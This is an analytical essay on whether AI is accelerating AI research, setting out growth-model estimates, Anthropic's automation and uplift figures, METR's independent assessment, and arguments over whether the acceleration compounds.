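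The shortcut also requires steady growth, and AI research may no longer be growing steadily. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If this compute counts as research effort, effort may recently have grown far faster than the older figures suggest. Dividing last year's software progress by this year's growth in effort would make r look low even if returns had not changed.

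### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A model that averages people and chips into one quantity does not show how far more of one can make up for less of the other. This matters because a software-driven explosion would multiply the number of researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed, so millions of AI researchers might be left waiting for their experiments to run.

Whitfill and Wu describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Researchers and compute can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, but each is of little use without the other if σ is below 1. If the two have equal weight and compute is fixed, having 100 times as many researchers multiplies effective research effort by about 30 when σ is 2, by 10 when σ is 1, and by less than 2 when σ is 0.5. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double research effort.

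The condition for runaway growth changes accordingly:

- If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's weight in research. With λ = 0.6 and a weight of two-thirds, the product is 0.4. That is below a β of 0.5, so progress slows even though r is 1.2.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

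They estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs should use σ% more compute per worker. Their data consist of 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

The analysis has two versions. In the baseline version, the second input to research is total compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. In the other version, the second input is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs, and the estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without additional experiments.

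An invented example shows how the same facts can support both results. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages and a company triples its compute per worker. Its spending has shifted towards the input that became cheaper, which implies a σ of about 1.6. But if a full-size experiment now needs four times as much compute, each one costs twice as much as before, and the company runs only three-quarters as many per worker. Spending has then shifted towards experiments even though they became more expensive, which implies a σ of about 0.4.

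Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are weak. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The data on research compute are the weakest. They come from a single press report that put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute, a ratio Whitfill and Wu applied to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.

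Assuming the wrong constant ratio would not affect σ, because it would shift every observation by the same amount, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The assumption also means the second version contains no separate information about experiments. It tests only whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when labour was relatively expensive, and they did not.

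The baseline result is also sensitive to the choice of years and the method of pricing compute. σ falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 with a different method of pricing compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. The second version gave values near or below zero in every check.

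The dispute is about whether small experiments predict what will happen in large models. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the compute an experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more experiments. This is true for experiments on models of a fixed capability. Whitfill and Wu note, however, that the same algorithms also improve the company's largest model, so the number of experiments it can run at the level of that model stays the same. This limit matters little to a research team that can learn what it needs from models a thousandth of the size. It would matter even less if AI systems doing the research became steadily better than people at extrapolating from small models, but the estimates assume that this ability stays constant.

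### Breaking the feedback into three links

The models so far assume that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, while AI does only part of it. They divide the loop into three links:

1. When research effort rises, software becomes more efficient. The strength of this link is r.
2. When software becomes more efficient, models become more capable.
3. When models become more capable, research effort rises, because each hour of work achieves more.

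Each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The product of the three elasticities is the strength of the whole loop. If it is above 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration.

They use r = 1 for the first link, assuming that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the relation between training compute and Epoch AI's capabilities index. If better software raises the index as much as an equivalent increase in compute, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r = 1, the next doubling of efficiency requires double the research effort, so the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort. That gives their threshold of about a 15% increase in research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the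 condition if changing to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

The third link is the least certain. The estimate of 9% a point comes from comparing uplift at two dates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. At that time, studies had not established that AI gave engineers any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic staff reported an uplift of about four times in a 2026 survey. A fourfold rise spread evenly over 16 points is 9% a point.

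Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers, which they also cite, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The strength of the loop under these figures, for three of the values of r calculated above, is:

| Rise in research effort over 16 points | r = 0.83 | r = 1 | r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
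| 2 times | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the highest uplift combined with the fastest estimate of software progress gives a value above 1, so the finding that feedback was not yet self-sustaining holds under most changes to the inputs. The finding would be even stronger if the calculation accounted for labour being only one part of research. If people account for a third of research spending and inputs combine with σ = 1, a fourfold uplift for every engineer raises research effort by only 59%.

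However, the average over 16 points may hide a recent change. If uplift rose from 1 to 2 over the first 12 points and from 2 to 4 over the last four, the average would still be 9% a point, but the last four points would have brought 19% each, which is above the threshold. Because the figure has been rising, Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

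The second link treats better software and more compute as interchangeable, but work by Hans Gundlach and others suggests that many software improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which capability equals compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. With compute at 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. In this version, an explosion on fixed hardware would stall once efficiency matched compute. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they or their AI systems would have reason to look for algorithms that don't depend on larger scales.

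These low estimates of present feedback are consistent with Eth and Davidson's conclusion that r is probably above 1. Under full automation in Jones's equation, the second and third links together have a strength of 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. The strength of the whole loop is then r. In the calibration for today's systems, those two links together have a strength of at most about 0.56. Feedback could therefore be too weak now but strong enough after full automation. The disagreement is then about how much the links would strengthen as automation increases, and whether compute would limit them.

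### Several loops together

AI can improve things other than software. A 2026 paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek extends the model to networks in which progress in one area helps another. Cunningham and colleagues build on this paper.

Suppose one group of researchers works on software for training models and another on software for running them. A 1% gain in either kind of software raises the rate of progress in its own area by 0.7% and in the other area by 0.4%. Neither area can sustain an acceleration on its own. But if both improve by 1%, both rates of progress rise by 1.1%, which is more than proportional, so both areas accelerate.

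Revenue can also create a feedback loop, because better AI models earn money that pays for the chips and data used to make still better ones. Adding such loops to an economic model can only strengthen its feedback, so a calculation that leaves them out may miss an acceleration. These loops are probably slower, since someone has to manufacture the chips, and they don't support the claim that an explosion could happen on fixed hardware.

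One of these extra loops looks weak at present. METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars in each run. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. Spending more on running today's agents seems a poor substitute for better agents, at least on a task that people have already worked on extensively.

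### Naam's estimate

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam uses the same model but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. The central figures of Cunningham and colleagues give the loop a strength of 0.56, which means it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself.

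Other plausible inputs put the shortfall in Naam's range. An uplift of 1.4 times gives a loop of strength 0.14, which would have to be about seven times stronger to reach 1. The fourfold uplift gives a shortfall of about five times if labour accounts for only a third of research. A factor of 5 to 10 is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it depends on converting engineers' survey answers into a rise in research effort, and nobody has measured that conversion.

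Naam also argues that progress in AI has required exponentially more resources and that the pace of improvement shows no sign of accelerating. He cites data from OpenAI which suggest that AI can still automate only short pieces of research. He expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies, but acknowledges that he may be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

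His choice of measures is open to objection because the capability index may not cover the abilities that speed up research. A public index may miss skills that companies train for internal use, and it excludes models they have not released. METR has since reported, in the study that Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* discusses, that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate, but it relied on the company's own index, which outsiders cannot check. The units of Epoch's index do not affect the strength of the loop. If Epoch multiplied every score by ten, each point would bring a tenth as much extra research, but each doubling of efficiency would bring ten times as many points.

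The loop's present strength is also a poor guide to when it will cross the threshold of 1. If the strength is 0.14 and doubles every year, it passes 1 in just under three years. If it starts at 0.56 and rises by 0.02 a year, it takes 22 years to reach 1. Naam's factor describes how far the loop is from the threshold, but neither he nor Cunningham and colleagues have enough measurements to establish how fast its strength is changing.

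### The data that would narrow the range

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could publish without giving away their methods. Three would help most:

- How much computing power each model since 2024 took to train. Outsiders could then estimate how fast software has improved, which at present decides whether r is below 1 or above 2.
- How companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models, and how fast each part is growing. No public data exist on the last of these.
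- How much of the technical progress comes from AI, for example the share of accepted improvements that AI systems produced.

They also propose ways to learn whether researchers can replace experiments. The most informative is to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to save money. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Answers of 10%, 15% and 80% would suggest that each input is worth much more with the other than alone, and that adding AI researchers without adding chips would bring relatively little progress. Answers of 50%, 15% and 70% would suggest that extra researchers can achieve a good deal with existing chips. Managers may guess badly, but they have seen teams run short of both researchers and compute.

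### Using r beyond the data

Fitted models improve on bare growth equations mainly by making disagreements specific. They tie p, which a bare equation leaves as a free choice, to measurable rates of progress and effort, and they show which missing number would change the conclusion. Whitfill and Wu's estimates narrowed a vague argument about bottlenecks to a question about the size of experiments, though they did not settle whether compute would stop an explosion.

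The data behind these fits do not cover the conditions of an intelligence explosion. Researchers estimate r from a period when a human workforce grew two- or threefold a year, then apply it to AI workforces that may be thousands of times larger and consist of copies of a few models. The old data do not determine λ for such a workforce. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that extra agents help mostly with speed, and that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, though he grants that the experimental evidence is thin. If he is right, λ could fall as the workforce grows. In the first table, a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 turned acceleration into a slowdown.

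β may change as well. Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 again, and suppose that β rises by only 0.02 with each doubling of efficiency. After five doublings it equals λ and the acceleration stops, with progress just 23% faster than at the start. An economist who had estimated r correctly at 1.2 would have predicted a runaway.

How far these models extrapolate beyond the data depends on r. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about nine and a half doublings of efficiency. With r = 2, a tenfold acceleration takes fewer than seven further doublings, which is less than the range already observed. With r = 1.2, it takes 33, so the estimate would have to stay accurate over more than three times the observed range.

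## Measuring the feedback inside AI companies

The economic models depend on how much AI speeds up research, which Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate from survey answers. AI companies have better records. They can measure how much work AI does, estimate the uplift it gives researchers, and track the *acceleration factor*, the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. These measures can differ widely. At Anthropic in 2026, AI wrote most of the code, staff estimated that it made them 4 to 12 times as productive, and the company's models improved about twice as fast as before.

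### How much of the work AI does

Favaro and Clark's 80% figure counts code that Claude wrote and the company merged into its shared codebase. It doesn't show how long people would have taken to write the same code, or whether they would have written it at all.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research tasks instead of lines of code. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI is fully autonomous. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt with human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but had not reached full autonomy in any area the company measured. Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such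 ratings, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

The share of a project's work that AI does is not enough to determine how much faster the project finishes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the project would finish 1.35 times as fast. If nobody was waiting for the tasks in that 26%, the project would finish no sooner. The 26% also excludes tasks that people still lead, which AI can speed up too.

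At AL4, people still write the prompt and oversee the work, so a high rating does not show that AI could run a research project by itself. In the experiment Salvaggio cites, the agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

### From merged code to uplift

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. According to the summary site Mentat, Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure implies for uplift. The conclusion is his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

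Suppose researchers used to spend a fraction β of their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, multiplying code output by M gives an uplift of:

U = M^β

Kwa sets β at ½, roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable. With that value, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

This model assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between code and other research work is 1. Kwa shows that other values hardly change the answer:

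| σ | Coding speed-up needed to produce 8 times the code | Time now spent on code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is of little use without other work, researchers shift their time away from coding. To produce eight times as much code, they must then write it 23 times as fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code can replace other work, they spend most of their time coding and need a smaller speed-up. The close agreement is partly luck, because the effect of σ almost disappears when code output has grown by a factor near e², or 7.4.

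The choice of β matters much more. The uplift would be exactly 2 if coding took a third of researchers' time, and 1.7 if it took a quarter. Kwa says he is substantially uncertain about β and that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

The calculation also treats a line of AI-written code as equal to a line from before 2025. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (range 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code is padded by the same factor, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4. In a version of Kwa's model where AI speeds up critical code less than routine code, this correction lowers the uplift from 2.3–2.7 to 1.8–2.1.

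Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa doubts that newer models write much wordier code than the ones just before them, so padding probably doesn't explain most of the increase. But researchers may also be writing programs they wouldn't have written by hand, such as a web page for viewing long agent runs, or spending more time on code because it has become fun. His central estimate for coding agents alone is an uplift of about 2.5. AI's help with other work would raise this.

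If compute is unchanged, research speeds up by less than the uplift, because experiments also need compute. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the speed of research equals roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of 3.5.

### Asking researchers and timing them

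Surveys skip the code and ask people about their productivity directly. In the Anthropic survey that gave a median uplift of about four times, 130 researchers took part, and Mentat reports that the company thought even this answer was probably inflated. By October 2026, staff using the most capable internal model put their uplift at around 12 times on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

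The October figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier asked Anthropic to publish the question and how long people spent answering it. In a May review, METR (2026) also found that a survey in the company's February 2026 risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

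People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by allowing AI on some tasks, forbidding it on others, and timing both. But when METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial underestimates the gain. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. It could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. In February 2026 it concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

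### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers first measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, then looked for the cause. They worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November.

Anthropic gave the researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, staff numbers, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and figures for its spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, the company withheld information it considered too sensitive.

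The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

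Training compute could explain such a change only if its growth had sped up. Suppose a company's index used to rise by 10 points a year, 5 from larger training runs and 5 from better software, and now rises by 19. If training compute still grows at the same percentage rate, larger runs still add about 5 points a year, so software must now add about 14, nearly three times as much as before. METR had the compute records and was confident that the growth of training compute had not sped up in a way that explained the acceleration. This finding does not cover the compute used for experiments, which is a separate input to research.

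According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. In the example, AI would account for 7.2 of the 9 extra points. Without it, the index would rise by 11.8 points a year instead of 19, so AI use would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6, not 1.9. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

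Staff told METR that most of AI's contribution came from assisting people rather than from fully autonomous work, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of these limits had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

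The researchers had not expected this result. METR explains that a clear acceleration would have been surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably fast. The team still disagreed after seeing the data, though most project members came to accept a figure of about two.

### Baselines, benchmarks and redactions

The factor of 1.9 depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison. METR notes that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company averaged 10 points a year over the whole period but 13 in its best sustained stretch, a current rate of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.5 times the best.

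The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Training with a verifier works best on these tasks, so a model's score may rise faster than its ability to do open-ended research. METR lists this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. But it also had evidence that the index sometimes grew more slowly than models' real-world effects, and that some growth rates had recently risen further.

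Better benchmarks may not be easy to find. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Outsiders cannot check the assessment, which is its most serious weakness. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR admits that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

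Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

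Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it receives access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had reasons to appear both fast and safe. METR reached its own conclusions but did not choose which evidence to publish, so its conclusions deserve more trust than a company's own claim and less than a study that others can repeat.

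### Why Anthropic's figures changed

Anthropic had published several lower estimates earlier in the year. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the figures from two of Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report.

| 2026 | Document | Estimate |
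|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview system card | "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI |
| August | Public risk report | research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | central estimate just below 2 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| By early November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |
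| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 on the index, about 2 overall |

Some of the rise may be real, since the models improved during these months. But the Haiku card and METR's assessment differ because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three such models finished training between July and October. As Zvi points out, one can still argue from the public models alone that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same.

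The documents also estimate different things. The April card estimated the speed-up that AI had caused, while the index measures how much faster the models improved for any reason. So a company could truthfully report that its models improved 1.9 times as fast and still deny that AI had doubled its pace.

In August, the public and private versions differed mainly in wording. In the private version, Anthropic said its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

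The number matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold requires progress to be, or Anthropic to expect it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In a filing for its share sale in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. Her reading is plausible for a factor of 2, but METR compares progress with a whole earlier period rather than the fastest sustained rate within it, so a strict comparison could give a lower figure.

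### A steeper line or a rising curve

An acceleration factor compares two average rates, so it does not show whether progress jumped once to a faster rate or has been speeding up all along.

Epoch AI tested this on data from 2023 onwards by fitting several curves and checking how well each predicted data left out of the fit. On three of four measures, including Epoch's capabilities index and METR's time horizon, progress had clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Two straight lines described these three measures best, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, then improved about two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several steadily steepening curves also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

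A pair of lines suggests that a new training method made progress faster, which can happen without any feedback from AI to research. One would expect a steepening curve if each generation of models sped up work on the next, but such a curve could also have other causes. The data fit both descriptions, and even a perfect fit to a finite record could not show that growth is singular.

Epoch's result also complicates METR's comparison, because METR's baseline period includes the arrival of reasoning models. Suppose a company gained 7 points a year for the first 11 months of the baseline and 15 points a year for the other 8, after adopting reasoning models. Its average over the baseline is 10.4 points a year. If it continues at 15, it appears to have accelerated by a factor of 1.4 in October 2025, although its pace didn't change then. This could account for part of METR's factor of 1.9, but probably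 not all.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra reverses the usual calculation and asks how much AI must be speeding up each researcher if it has doubled the overall pace of progress.

Cotra first separates the contributions of training compute and software to AI progress. AI research speeds up only software, so software has to accelerate by more than the total. If the two used to contribute equally, doubling the overall rate of progress requires software to improve three times as fast. If software contributed two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

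The next step is to separate researchers' labour from the compute they use for experiments. If the two matter equally, the uplift to labour must be the square of the software acceleration, or 4 to 9 times.

Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Human staff numbers keep growing at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed after several months is about tenfold. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days of work time for each calendar day. This would help more than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

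Her estimate agrees with the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but this is weak support because the staff figure comes from the informal polls and her own allows for values well above or below 10. Her calculation is also sensitive to the weight it gives labour. If labour counted for only a third of research, as in one of the earlier economic calculations, a software acceleration of 2 to 3 would need an uplift of 8 to 27, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder to make.

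Running the first two steps forwards from the available uplift figures shows how far they disagree. This version gives compute and software equal weight, does the same for labour and experiments, and ignores the fact that discoveries get harder:

| Uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (Kwa's simplest model, coding only) | 1.7 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| 4 (survey of 130 researchers) | 2 times | 1.5 times |
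| 12 (October polls) | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The uplift Kwa derived from merged code would therefore explain only about a third of the acceleration METR measured. AI may help far more with the rest of research than the code figures indicate, uplift may have risen sharply since June, or something other than AI may have caused much of the acceleration. METR's hidden evidence might show which explanation is right, since it included data on algorithmic efficiency and on who contributed what.

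### Whether the acceleration compounds

Cotra reasons that as models improve, they should speed up researchers more, which should produce better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds in this way, she writes, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Zvi concludes that full RSI, meaning RSI that needs no human help, may be less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

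The difficulty is that METR observed one acceleration, from the old pace to about twice that pace. Suppose the pace now changes after every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, and that it has just reached such a point. Three rules fit the same observation:

| Change in pace | Progress over the next year, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|
| None, so it stays at 2 | 2 |
| Rises by 1 each time | 3.3 |
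| Doubles each time | unlimited |

Under the doubling rule, the next two years' worth of progress takes six months, the following two years' worth takes three months, and so on, as in Solomonoff's series. A minimum generation time would prevent infinite progress in a finite time.

Growth rates can also rise for a while without any compounding. Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, using the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Their total revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up mainly because Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Once Anthropic makes up most of it, growth will level off near tenfold a year unless Anthropic itself accelerates. Research could behave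 similarly if AI greatly speeds up some tasks and not others.

Cotra's argument about easy discoveries also counts against compounding. If uplift must keep rising to hold the pace at 2, it must rise faster still to push the pace to 4. Under her simplest assumptions, with compute and software contributing equally at first, a pace of 4 requires software to progress at seven times its original rate, which requires an uplift of 49 even before discoveries get harder. That is possible if AI takes over most research, but the second doubling of the pace would be a much larger change than the first.

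OpenAI has published data on the length of real research tasks that its models complete with 80% reliability. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, this length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on benchmarks would suggest. OpenAI's data are weak evidence about Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, but they are a reason not to assume that a rise in benchmark scores carries over to ordinary research.

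Some evidence supports compounding. The uplift reported by staff doubled within months, and METR found that some growth rates were still rising. METR also saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration because it could see no bottleneck ahead. The next few months may not settle the matter, since a full year of scores left METR with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the pace, and three more months could hardly distinguish a pace of 2 from a pace of 3. The doubling rule would be easier to detect, because after nine months it would have produced four years' worth of progress at the old rate, compared with one and a half years' worth if the pace had stayed the same.
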